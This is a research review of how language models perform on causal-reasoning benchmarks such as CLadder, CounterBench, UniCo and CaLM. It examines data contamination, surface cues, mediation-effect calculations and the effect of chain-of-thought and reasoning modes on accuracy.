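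The deterministic counterfactual questions are stronger evidence. They give fixed rules instead of probabilities and ask what would have happened if one event had been different. The forest did no better than chance on them, while GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 93.4% right, so the model was not using the forest's cues.

### Have the models already seen CLadder?

Clarke and colleagues think the likeliest explanation for high scores is that models have learned CLadder's patterns from training data. To show that this is possible, they trained four open models on public CLadder questions and tested them on newly generated ones:

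| Model | Accuracy before training |
|---|---|
| Olmo3.1-32B | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% |
| Olmo3-7B | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.1% |

All four models scored above 80% after 2,000 training examples and above 94% after 16,000. The training rewarded only the final yes-or-no answer, with no steps in between. The models improved at about the same rate despite their very different sizes, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that they were learning superficial patterns.

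Some of the test questions may have appeared word for word in the models' training examples. For three of the ten question types, the generator can produce fewer than 1,200 different questions, and Clarke and colleagues included all of them in the test. These questions make up 15% of the test.

It is harder to establish what data commercial models were trained on. People have copied CLadder's data into many public collections since 2023, and more than 20 other evaluations have used it. Newer models score higher, but they are also more capable in general. Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli noted in *CausalARC* (2025) that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, produced text in CLadder's style without being asked. This suggests that o4-mini was trained on the data, but not that its scores depended on it.

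The results on collider bias questions suggest the opposite. These questions describe two variables that both affect a third, and ask whether one of the two affects the other. It never does, so the answer is always no if the question asks whether there is an effect, and always yes if it asks whether there is none. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should find these questions very easy, but most of the OpenAI models Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 50% and 63%. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which scored 94.5%.

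GPT-5.5 with reasoning also did about equally well on every version of the data, scoring 94.7% on the newly generated questions, 94.2% on the easy version and 94.5% on the hard one. If it had been associating each story with a fixed direction, reversing the directions should have lowered its score. It also scored 95.2% on stories that contradict common sense. These results don't rule out exposure to CLadder, but they count against memorised questions and familiar stories as the main reason for this model's score.

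### Deleting parts of the question

Clarke and colleagues also tested whether accuracy would fall sharply without information that the correct calculation requires. Deleting the background, the causal graph or both lowered five frontier models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

This may be weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because a model that understood the graph might not lose much more accuracy without it. About a quarter of the questions are about overall probabilities or correlations, which a model can calculate without a graph. In others, a model can guess at the graph from the remaining numbers. For example, if a question gives separate recovery rates for severe and mild patients, along with the share of each, a model can guess that it should average over severity.

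Clarke and colleagues next deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. They argue that it should have dropped to 50%, because nobody could calculate the answers any more.

But a good guesser can beat 50% when only one number is missing. If the remaining probability is 0.9, the missing one is probably lower. If both numbers were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, guessing this way would be right 75% of the time.

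That trick doesn't work when all the probabilities are removed, so the models must have used the story, the graph or the wording. The collider bias questions need no numbers, but they make up only 4% of the total and could add about two points. General knowledge may explain more. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) calls CLadder perhaps the most advanced causal test then available, but warns that models may answer from prior knowledge about causes. CLadder's prompts tell models to imagine a self-contained, hypothetical world, but models may not follow that instruction.

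A model that guesses well without the numbers may still use them when they are given, just as a student who can do a calculation will also make a sensible guess if part of the question is missing.

Deleting a single word could sharply change GPT-5.2's accuracy. The model answered one question about an overall probability correctly in all 100 attempts, but was wrong almost every time after Clarke and colleagues removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variables, it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any one of several words raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

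A model that did the calculation would not be so sensitive to irrelevant words. But GPT-5.2 may not have been calculating, because the word-deletion results appear to come from the version without reasoning. On this type of question, it scored 74.9% without reasoning and 99.1% with it. The word-deletion results are good evidence that its answers without reasoning are unreliable, but little evidence of how it answers with reasoning.

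Xu and colleagues added information to CLadder questions. Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy less than a counterfactual assumption that changed something stated earlier, and combining two alterations lowered it further. This fits with models relying on fixed patterns, since a model that only compares the first two numbers would miss a change at the end. But the counterfactual assumption also adds a step, so the questions may just have been harder.

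### The transfer test on CounterBench

Models that have learned to reason causally should also do well on a similar test. Clarke and colleagues tested this with *CounterBench*, a set of 1,200 yes/no questions from Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025). Each question gives rules linking five to nine events with made-up names, then asks whether the last event would occur if one or more of the others did not. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions.

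The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3% without reasoning and 52.1% with it. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder does not carry over to this test.

The wording of CounterBench may be partly to blame. Dai and colleagues give this question as an example of its ambiguity:

- Blaf causes Ziklo.
- Either Blaf or Ziklo is enough to cause Trune.
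- Trune leads to Vork, which leads to Lumbo.
- Blaf has a 20% chance of occurring.
- Trune has occurred.

The official answer is that Lumbo would occur without Ziklo. If "causes" means that the effect occurs exactly when its cause does, Ziklo can't occur without Blaf. Trune's occurrence then shows that Blaf occurred, and Blaf would have led to Lumbo even without Ziklo.

But in ordinary English, "Blaf causes Ziklo" doesn't rule out other causes of Ziklo. Ziklo might have occurred without Blaf and caused Trune by itself. In that case, Lumbo would not occur without Ziklo. Since Blaf is fairly unlikely, "no" is also a reasonable answer.

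Two PhD students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions, so people can answer them reliably. But Chen and colleagues first gave the students practice examples and detailed guidelines, and had them discuss how to interpret the questions. The models that Clarke and colleagues tested had no such preparation and had to answer in one word.

Scores on CounterBench also depend heavily on the prompt. With a standard prompt, Chen and colleagues got 52.8% from GPT-4o, close to the 52.2% that Clarke and colleagues found. Instructions to extract the graph, identify the type of question and work through the calculation raised this to 75.8%. Chen and colleagues' own prompt, CoIn, raised it to 89.4%. CoIn includes worked examples and instructions to turn the rules into "and", "or" and "not", so it explains the conventions as well as the steps. Dai and colleagues got 68.3%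 from Olmo3.1-32B, while Clarke and colleagues got 50.4% from the same model.

A model can also score near 50% without guessing randomly. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. A model that consistently read the rules differently from the test's designers could also give the same answer every time. That might explain why GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 52.1% here but 93.4% on CLadder's similar deterministic counterfactuals. Counting its yes answers would be a simple way to check.

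CounterBench also has surface cues. The random forest scored 79.1% on it, well above every commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tested. One likely cue is the word "or". If every rule in a chain needs all its causes, removing the first event stops the last one, and the answer is no. A yes usually requires a second route to the last event or a rule that works in reverse, so a yes is more likely when the rules contain "or" or "not".

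After training on 4,000 CLadder questions, the open models improved on CounterBench from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. Something they learned must have carried over, whether causal reasoning, the two tests' shared phrasing or cues like the word "or". It is therefore harder to explain the commercial models' scores by exposure to CLadder, because similar exposure should have helped them on CounterBench too.

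### How UniCo filters out easy questions

Dai and colleagues found a related problem while building UniCo. They call a question "causally naive" if a calculation from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy gives the right answer. For example, a model can answer some ATE questions correctly with the observed difference. Before filtering, 57.9% of their intervention and counterfactual questions were causally naive.

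For ATE questions, their filter uses a rule from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for converting between interventions and observations. It works in two steps:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the treatment.
2. Check whether any open path still connects the treatment to the outcome.

Deleting the arrows that leave the treatment removes its influence on the outcome, so any remaining connection between the two comes from something else, such as a confounder. If no connection remains, the outcome has the same distribution whether the treatment is observed or imposed, and the question is naive.

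The question about the chain from drug to blood pressure to strokes is naive, because deleting the drug's arrow leaves the drug connected to nothing. The hospital question is not, because treatment and recovery are still connected through severity after the arrow from treatment to recovery is deleted.

Counterfactual questions need a different check. Many describe what happened and then ask what would have happened under a different treatment. If the treatment can't affect any of the observed facts, those facts only narrow down the group of cases. The model can then treat the question as one about an intervention within that group, without comparing two versions of the same case.

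The generator rejects some of the naive questions and draws new ones. This reduced the overall share of naive questions to 37.9%, though the aim was below 30% for every type. Questions about direct and indirect effects were the hardest to fix, and around 90% of them remained naive. A question that passes the filter may still have a shortcut, because for some question types the check catches only certain kinds of shortcut.

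Qwen3-8B got 29.3% of the naive questions right and 17.1% of the others. Training on a same-sized set without the filter lowered accuracy on UniCo by only 1.7%, so the easier questions did little harm in training. They matter more in a test, where they can raise a model's score even if it doesn't understand interventions.

### What a diagnostic question looks like

UniCo's filter is designed for numerical answers. Yes/no questions need a stricter filter, because the observed difference gives the right answer whenever it has the same sign as the ATE. A yes/no question is diagnostic only if the two have opposite signs.

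The hospital records provide one. A question could state that 58% of treated patients and 62% of untreated patients recovered, then give the recovery rates with and without S and the share of patients with S in each treatment group. It could then ask whether treating everyone, instead of no one, would make recovery more likely. If S is severity, which affects both treatment and recovery, the ATE is +0.2 and the answer is yes, whereas comparing the two overall recovery rates gives no.

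If a set contained only such questions, a model could answer them correctly by reversing the answer it would get from the first two numbers alone. Pairing each question with one that has the same numbers but a different graph prevents this. For example, if S is instead a complication that the treatment can cause, the ATE is −0.04 and the answer is no.

| Method | S affects treatment | Treatment affects S |
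|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | No |
| Compare the first two numbers | No | No |
| Always adjust for S | Yes | Yes |

Each shortcut gets exactly one question in each pair right. If a model gets credit only for answering both correctly, each shortcut scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. Made-up variable names would stop the model from using general knowledge about illnesses and complications. Deleting the graph would also be a fairer test here, because the two questions would become identical and no method could average more than 50%.

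Clarke and colleagues suggest other safeguards. Test designers could build a generator whose patterns all hold in the real world, though Clarke and colleagues consider this unlikely to work. Designers could also keep the generator and its data private. Failing that, researchers should compare language models with a simple model trained on the same public data. This comparison takes little compute and would have shown from the start how few of CLadder's ATE questions can distinguish a language model from a random forest.

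A model could still learn from the paired questions to adjust for S when its arrow points to the treatment and not when the arrow points the other way. But that pattern is the correct causal rule for these two graphs. Testing the model on larger graphs, where it is less obvious which variables to adjust for, would show whether it had learned the general rule or only these two cases.

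## Splitting a total effect into direct and indirect parts

Researchers have done little to test whether language models can find a missing local effect by division. The closest evidence comes from mediation questions, where the task is to split a treatment's effect into an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable (the mediator), and a direct effect, which does not.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also promotes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill may cause some clots directly and prevent others indirectly. Even if its total effect on clots were zero, it could endanger women who would not have become pregnant without it.

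### Natural direct and indirect effects

Let M₀ and M₁ be the values the mediator would have, for the same person, without and with the treatment. Y(1, M₀) is then the outcome with the treatment on and the mediator at its untreated value. Pearl defines the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) as:

NDE = E[Y(1, M₀)] − E[Y(0, M₀)]

NIE = E[Y(0, M₁)] − E[Y(0, M₀)]

Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The direct effect is how the drug would change the disease if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. A manufacturer that wanted to remove the headaches would need to know the direct effect. The indirect effect is how the disease would change if patients did not get the drug but took as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

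Both are counterfactual quantities, so a trial can't measure them directly. But if the graph is known, every variable in it is observed and the noise terms are independent, Pearl shows that ordinary data are enough. With no confounding, the calculation uses the mediation formulas:

NDE = Σₘ (E[Y | X = 1, M = m] − E[Y | X = 0, M = m]) × P(M = m | X = 0)

NIE = Σₘ E[Y | X = 0, M = m] × (P(M = m | X = 1) − P(M = m | X = 0))

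If the mediator is a yes/no variable, the NIE is the treatment's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome among untreated cases, so calculating it is a small composition problem.

In a linear model, the NDE is the coefficient on the direct arrow from treatment to outcome. The NIE is found by multiplying the coefficients along each path through the mediators and summing these products, so the NDE and NIE add up to the total effect.

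### Why the parts may not add up

In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. The drug cures the patient, so its total effect is 1. The drug without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is 0. Aspirin without the drug also does nothing, so the indirect effect is 0. If either the drug or aspirin alone were enough for a cure, both parts would be 1 and their sum would be 2.

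The general formula uses the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment:

Total effect = NDE − reversed NIE

Reversed NIE = E[Y(1, M₀)] − E[Y(1, M₁)]

For Pearl's patient, the reversed NIE is 0 − 1 = −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model, reversing the change only reverses the sign of the effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

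Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring the indirect effect with the treatment on, as E[Y(1, M₁)] − E[Y(1, M₀)]. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) traces this split to Robins and Greenland, who called the parts the "pure direct effect" and the "total indirect effect". These always add up to the total effect. But *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) points out that the split is not unique, because one can instead measure the direct effect with the mediator at its treated value and the indirect effect with the treatment off. For Pearl's patient, the Robins and Greenland split attributes the whole cure to the aspirin, and the alternative attributes it all to the drug.

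### A worked example

The aircraft story from UniCo contains everything needed for a mediation question. The extra sensor affects the chance of useful data directly, and also indirectly, because it changes how often the crew deploys the dust collector. Averaged over the two setups, the crew deploys the collector on 12.8% of missions without the sensor and 57.0% with it. Combining each deployment rate with each sensor setting gives four chances of useful data:

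| Sensor on board | Collector deployed as often as | Chance of useful data |
|---|---|---|
| No | Without the sensor | 0.6966 |
| Yes | With the sensor | 0.6872 |
| Yes | Without the sensor | 0.6452 |
| No | With the sensor | 0.6294 |

For example, the third figure is 0.633 × 0.872 + 0.728 × 0.128. The effects are:

- Total: 0.6872 − 0.6966 = −0.0094
- Direct: 0.6452 − 0.6966 = −0.0514
- Indirect: 0.6294 − 0.6966 = −0.0672

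The direct and indirect effects add up to −0.1186, more than 12 times the total effect. This happens because deploying the collector lowers the chance of useful data without the sensor (from 0.716 to 0.564) but raises it with the sensor (from 0.633 to 0.728). Pearl's formula gives the right total by subtracting the reversed NIE from the direct effect. The reversed NIE is 0.6452 − 0.6872 = −0.0420, so the total is −0.0514 + 0.0420 = −0.0094.

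The indirect effect is +0.0420 instead of −0.0672 if it is measured with the sensor on board. Because the sign changes, a yes/no question about whether the sensor helps through the collector has two defensible answers unless it includes a definition of the indirect effect.

### Scores on numerical questions

UniCo uses Pearl's definitions. Dai and colleagues found that most models did much worse on these questions than on the ATE:

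| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.8% | 6.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 7.1% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.9% | 18.7% | 38.9% |
| Olmo3-7B | 7.3% | 8.1% | 29.6% |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 26.9% | 25.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.0% | 35.0% | 58.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini answered only 100 questions of each type, so its scores on direct effects and the ATE are too close to tell apart.

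The table's labels may be wrong, so it isn't reliable evidence that indirect effects are harder. Dai and colleagues also report Qwen3-8B's accuracy separately for questions with and without confounding between the mediator and the outcome. Combining those figures gives 7.1% for direct effects and 13.2% for indirect effects, the reverse of the scores above, so one set of labels must have been swapped.

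Confounding of this kind explains little of the difficulty, because about 90% of the mediation questions have none. On the questions without it, Qwen3-8B got 13.9% right for one type of effect and 7.8% for the other, compared with 48.6% on ATE questions where the observed difference was enough to answer them.

CaLM also has numerical mediation questions. When Chen, Peng and colleagues tested 28 models on CaLM in 2024, the best score on its numerical questions was 27.0%, from GPT-3.5-turbo. That figure also covers other causal quantities. Chen, Chen and Lu later tested stronger models:

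| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 43.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0% | 20.0% |

Qwen3-235B scored 23.0% and 0%, but its near-zero ATE score had already suggested a problem with how it gave its answers.

No type of effect was consistently harder across models. o3 did far better on indirect effects, while Llama 3.3 did far better on direct ones. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. CaLM's template for direct effects includes the hypothetical condition that "the mediator keeps constant", but doesn't name the mediator or give its value.

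Some of these questions also don't require splitting an effect. One asks for the direct effect of humidity on rainfall in a graph with no mediator between them, so the direct effect equals the total effect. A model only has to subtract 0.3139 from 0.0469.

Another question asks for the indirect effect of "axcm" on "gitz" through "chfs". Raising axcm lowers the chance that chfs is low from 0.6173 to 0.3295. With axcm low, the chance that gitz is low is 0.1300 if chfs is low and 0.0134 if chfs is high. The answer is (0.3295 − 0.6173) × (0.1300 − 0.0134) = −0.0336. Axcm affects gitz only through chfs, so this is also its total effect, and the question tests multiplication along a chain.

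### Scores on yes/no questions

CLadder asks only whether a direct or indirect effect is positive or negative. Clarke and colleagues report these scores:

| Method | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.3% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 69.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 91.1% | 93.5% |

GPT-4 got 98.5% on CLadder's ATE questions, so mediation was harder for it. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning beat the random forest by 10 to 12 points, which is better evidence of causal reasoning than its ATE score. Still, a model that ignored the mediator and gave the sign of the total effect would often be right, as in the aircraft example, where all three effects are negative.

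Some CLadder questions about indirect effects can be answered with the total effect. In one, "jyka" affects "yupt", which affects "kwox", and kwox has a 3% chance of occurring with or without jyka. The question is whether jyka makes kwox more likely through yupt. Dai and colleagues call the question unanswerable because it gives no probabilities for yupt. But jyka affects kwox only through yupt, so its indirect effect equals its total effect, which is zero to the nearest percentage point, and the official answer of "no" is reasonable.

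Smaller models do only slightly better than guessing on questions about direct and indirect effects. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tested five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, counting "yes" or "no" as a model's answer depending on which was more likely to be its first word. Average accuracy was 54.3% on direct effects and 52.2% on indirect effects. Replacing variable names such as "smoking" with placeholders lowered these averages to 51.3% and 49.0%, but the change varied so much between models that it may be due to chance. The same replacement lowered the average on ATE questions from 72.0% to 61.3%. Familiar names may have helped more on ATE questions because a model can recall that smoking causes cancer, but is less likely to have read how much of the effect passes through a particular mediator.

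### Formula or calculation?

A model can fail a mediation question because it does not recognise which quantity to calculate, remembers the wrong formula, adjusts for the wrong variables or makes an arithmetic mistake. The only detailed breakdown in these studies covers models that Chen, Chen and Lu had already trained on causal questions. One of them, trained on worked solutions, got 44% of direct effects and 36% of indirect effects wrong. If each type had 100 questions, that would be 80 wrong answers:

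| Main mistake | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to adjust for | 74 |
| Putting values into the formula | 4 |
| Working out the formula | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 1 |

This model was trained on many solutions containing the formulas, so it is unsurprising that it rarely got them wrong. A model without that training might make very different mistakes.

Results from DeepSeek-R1 suggest that recognising which quantity to compute matters too. CaLM's questions include an instruction such as "Consider the natural indirect effect". On reworded questions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 65.2% with the instruction and 37.5% without it, across seven causal quantities that include direct and indirect effects.

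The UniCo scores fit more than one explanation. Qwen3-8B is 42.9% accurate on conditional probabilities. If a mediation question required two or three of them, the model would answer between 8% and 18% correctly, again assuming independent errors, which is close to its actual scores of 7.1% and 13.2%. But in the aircraft example, the total effect uses nine of the probabilities in the story, while the direct and indirect effects use seven each. If arithmetic were the only obstacle, the total effect should be the hardest of the three.

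Researchers could separate these failures by first asking for the formula without any numbers, then giving the model the correct formula and asking for the calculation. A model that failed only the first step would have a recall problem.

### Checking that the effects fit together

UniCo, CaLM and CLadder score each question separately, so their results do not show whether a model's answers for direct, indirect and total effects are consistent with each other. To test this, researchers could ask a model for the total effect, the direct effect and the reversed indirect effect on the same graph, each in a separate conversation, and then check whether the answers satisfy Pearl's formula.

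It would be a mistake to test a model by checking whether its ordinary direct and indirect effects add up to the total. A model that answered the aircraft questions correctly would fail this test, while one that calculated the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total would pass. The second model would give an indirect effect of +0.0420, but the correct answer under Pearl's definition is −0.0672.

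The allowed error should also be a fixed amount rather than a percentage, because the total effect in the aircraft example is so small that a 10% tolerance would allow an error of less than 0.001. The answers would still need to be compared with the true values.

The same graphs could test whether a model can divide one effect by another. The sensor raises the deployment rate by 0.442, and its indirect effect is −0.0672. From those two numbers, a model should be able to calculate that deploying the collector without the sensor changes the chance of useful data by −0.0672 / 0.442 = −0.152.

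## Chain-of-thought prompts and reasoning models on calculation questions

Splitting the sensor's effect in the aircraft story into direct and indirect parts requires nine probabilities and several products and sums. A model can write out this calculation or answer directly, and the choice changes its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on some types of causal question.

### How written steps help and hurt

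A language model produces its reply roughly one word at a time, with limited computation for each word. If the reply has to begin with "yes" or "no", the whole calculation must fit into the computation before that word. If the model writes out its steps first, each intermediate result becomes part of the text, and the model can use it in the next step.

In one CLadder question, which Dai and colleagues reprint, the chance of "zuph" is 52%, and the chance of "uvzi" is 58% with zuph and 23% without it. The task is to decide whether uvzi is more likely than not. Its overall probability is the sum of two products, 0.52 × 0.58 = 0.302 and 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.110, which is 0.412, so the answer is no. (CLadder's official answer is yes, so a model that did the sum correctly would be marked wrong.) Calculating an effect across several links requires more intermediate results, at least one for each link.

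Written steps can also carry a mistake forward. Before doing any arithmetic, Qwen3-8B set up a comparison between forced deployment of the dust collector and current conditions, which were the wrong baseline. More steps also create more chances for error, as on the longer chains in the candy problem.

### Four things called chain of thought

Researchers use the term "chain of thought" for several different things, and a gain from one is not evidence for the others:

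| What the model gets | What it could add | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to think | Room to write steps | The same question with and without the instruction |
| Worked examples | A method and an answer format to copy | Examples with steps against examples with answers only |
| A prescribed procedure | A fixed order of steps | The procedure against a plain instruction to think |
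| Trained reasoning | Long reasoning, with habits such as checking and backtracking | The same model with reasoning on and off, free to write steps both times |

### Instructions and worked examples

CaLM compares examples that include written reasoning with examples that give only answers, a comparison missing from the candy experiment. Chen, Peng and colleagues gave 28 models nine kinds of prompt, including a plain question, an instruction to think step by step, three examples with only answers, and examples with written reasoning. On ATE questions, the three examples with only answers raised average accuracy by 25.0 points over the plain question, and the examples with written reasoning raised it by 22.4 points.

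For the average model, the written reasoning added nothing to what ordinary examples provided. Much of the gain from examples may come from learning what an answer should look like, including CaLM's conventions about decimal places and the order of subtraction. Across the whole test, telling models to think step by step without giving examples made little difference.

GPT-4 benefited much more from written reasoning. With worked examples, it answered 92.8% of ATE questions correctly, the best result for any model and prompt. It averaged 54.8% over all nine prompts, or about 50% over the other eight if each prompt counts equally. The pattern was similar for the effect of treatment on the treated, where GPT-4 got 89.9% with worked examples and averaged 40.9% over all the prompts. For this effect, worked examples raised the average model's accuracy by 30.4 points, while examples that gave only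 answers raised it by 16.7.

These high scores are better evidence that GPT-4 could carry out a calculation than that it could choose the right one. If the worked examples were about the same quantity as the question, they would have shown GPT-4 which formula to use, so it would only have had to substitute new numbers.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalEval*, ran similar comparisons on CLadder's yes/no questions, and later added models from early 2025:

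| Model | Answer directly | Reason first | Reason first, with two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 48.4% | 52.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.6% | 57.2% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.2% | 55.0% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.0% | 76.0% | 84.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 answered only 100 questions, so its scores have margins of error of 7 to 10 points. Even so, the instruction alone raised its score by 14 points, while the other four models gained little or nothing from it. An instruction to reason doesn't supply the steps, so it can help only a model that can already produce them.

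Answer-only examples again did as well as worked ones for the weaker models. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 59.2% with either kind, and Gemma 2 27B scored 64.0% with answers only. Format could have affected these scores too, since Yu and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it did not mark its final answer in the required way.

### CausalCoT, a prescribed procedure

Zhijing Jin and colleagues designed a prompt called CausalCoT alongside CLadder in 2023. It takes the model through six steps, shown here with the hospital example:

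1. **Extract the graph.** Severity affects treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery.
2. **Classify the question.** It asks for an average treatment effect.
3. **Formalise it.** The quantity is E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)].
4. **Gather the numbers.** These are the four recovery rates and the share of severe patients.
5. **Derive the formula.** Severity is a confounder, so the model should use the adjustment formula.
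6. **Compute.** The result is 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.2, so treatment makes recovery more likely.

The order of the steps makes some mistakes easy to locate. A model that misclassified the question as one about correlation could do every later step correctly and still get the wrong answer, −0.04.

CausalCoT raised GPT-4's accuracy on CLadder from 62.0% to 70.4%. Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, give the results by level:

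| Level | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with CausalCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 63.0% | 83.4% |
| Intervention | 62.8% | 67.5% |
| Counterfactual | 60.6% | 62.1% |

About three-quarters of CausalCoT's gain came from association questions, which involve no intervention. This may be because the prompt tells the model to derive a formula without supplying it, and recalling or working out the right formula is harder for interventions and counterfactuals. The intervention level also mixes ATE questions with other types, so its small gain is weak evidence about the ATE in particular. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on questions with nonsense names and 7.0 points on those that fit common sense, so the prompt did more than help GPT-4 recall familiar facts.

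Yu and colleagues compared CausalCoT with a plain instruction to reason. This tests whether CausalCoT's particular steps help, which a comparison with a bare question cannot do, since any written steps might raise the score. GPT-4o scored 69% with the plain instruction and 75% with CausalCoT, but on 100 questions a difference of that size could easily be chance. When GPT-4o could use a Python script for the calculations, it scored 76%.

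GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 45.0% with the procedure. On e-CARE, a set of two-option questions about everyday causes, it fell from 82.8% to 37.0%. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the most likely explanation is that the long prompt led GPT-3.5-turbo to give many answers in the wrong format.

Reasoning models seem to need the procedure less. Vamosi and Forkert tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B and a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Their main experiment used a version of CausalCoT, and they repeated part of it with the plainer prompt from Yu and colleagues. The DeepSeek model's accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% and 90.0% on association and 67.9% and 67.6% on counterfactuals. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on counterfactuals was also about the same with both prompts, but its accuracy on association dropped from 93.8%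 to 89.2% with the plainer prompt.

### Reasoning models on CLadder

Yu and colleagues reported 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1, 89.0% for o1 and 92.2% for o3-mini, close to the 94.8% averaged by three trained graduate students. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so comparing them roughly shows how much training to reason helps. R1 scored 16 points higher than V3 when V3's prompt only told it to reason, and 8 points higher when the prompt also included worked examples. With 100 questions each, the 8-point gap could be due to chance.

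Vamosi and Forkert's DeepSeek model scored only 78.0% on all 10,112 CLadder questions. They suggest that Yu and colleagues got a higher score because they either used the full-sized R1, which has 671 billion parameters, or happened to draw mostly association questions. Model size is a much better explanation, because a random sample of 100 questions would include about 31 association questions and would be extremely unlikely to consist mostly of them.

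Switching reasoning on and off in one model gives a cleaner comparison, because both versions have had the same exposure to CLadder. Clarke and colleagues did this with three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol gained less than the other two on every type of question below except correlation, partly because it already scored higher without reasoning. The other two gained more:

| Question type | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
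|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | 94.2% | 99.6% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Overall probability | 74.9% | 99.1% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
| Correlation | 66.6% | 94.1% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| Direct effect | 70.5% | 86.8% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| Indirect effect | 72.9% | 89.6% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 62.2% | 88.9% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

The ATE scores had little room to rise. Scores on questions about overall probabilities and correlations, which involve no intervention, rose by 16 to 28 points. As with CausalCoT, much of the benefit seems to come from doing ordinary probability calculations more reliably.

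The deterministic counterfactuals are the best evidence that reasoning helps with something other than arithmetic. They involve no probabilities, so easier arithmetic would not explain gains of 24 to 27 points, and neither would the shortcuts that the random forest used on other questions. Deterministic counterfactuals are more like the candy problem than an ATE calculation.

It is less clear that *trained* reasoning produced the gains. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers on CounterBench. If they did the same on CLadder, the models could not write out any steps when reasoning was switched off, and letting them do so might have closed part of the gap.

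Scores from separate papers suggest that, for 32B models, being able to write out steps at all may matter more than reasoning at length beforehand. Olmo3.1-32B scored 63.9% on CLadder in Clarke and colleagues' test and 78.0% in Dai and colleagues' test, which let models write out their work. Qwen3-32B scored 82.3% in Dai and colleagues' test with its long reasoning switched off, and 84.2% in Vamosi and Forkert's experiment with it on. But the prompts and settings differed, and Qwen3-32B had already learned to reason in training, which could also improve its answers with long reasoning off.

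On CounterBench, turning reasoning on did not improve GPT-5.5's score, which was 51.9% without it and 50.3% with it. The test's ambiguous rules might explain this, but the one-word answer limit does not, because reasoning takes place before the answer.

UniCo would be a better test of whether reasoning improves ATE calculations, but Dai and colleagues ran it only with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Running the same questions with and without reasoning, and comparing the gain on the ATE with the gain on the observed difference, would help show whether reasoning improves causal judgment or just arithmetic.

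### A debate between two models

Vamosi and Forkert also tested whether a second reasoning model could catch the first one's mistakes. Each CLadder question went through up to four rounds:

1. One model, chosen at random, answers and states how confident it is.
2. The other model reads the answer and a short explanation, and looks for flaws. If it agrees, the debate ends.
3. If it disagrees, the first model defends its answer or changes it.
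4. If they still disagree, the second model replies once more, and its answer is final.

| Level | Qwen3 alone | DeepSeek alone | Debate, Qwen3 first | Debate, DeepSeek first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 93.8% | 90.7% | 96.2% | 94.6% |
| Intervention | 89.8% | 77.3% | 93.5% | 89.1% |
| Counterfactual | 71.5% | 67.9% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| All | 84.2% | 78.0% | 89.4% | 87.5% |

Argument may have contributed little to the DeepSeek model's large gain on intervention questions. Its final score was slightly below Qwen3's score alone, so it could have done as well by adopting Qwen3's answers. On counterfactual questions, however, both models' final scores were well above what either had scored alone, so they must have corrected some of each other's mistakes.

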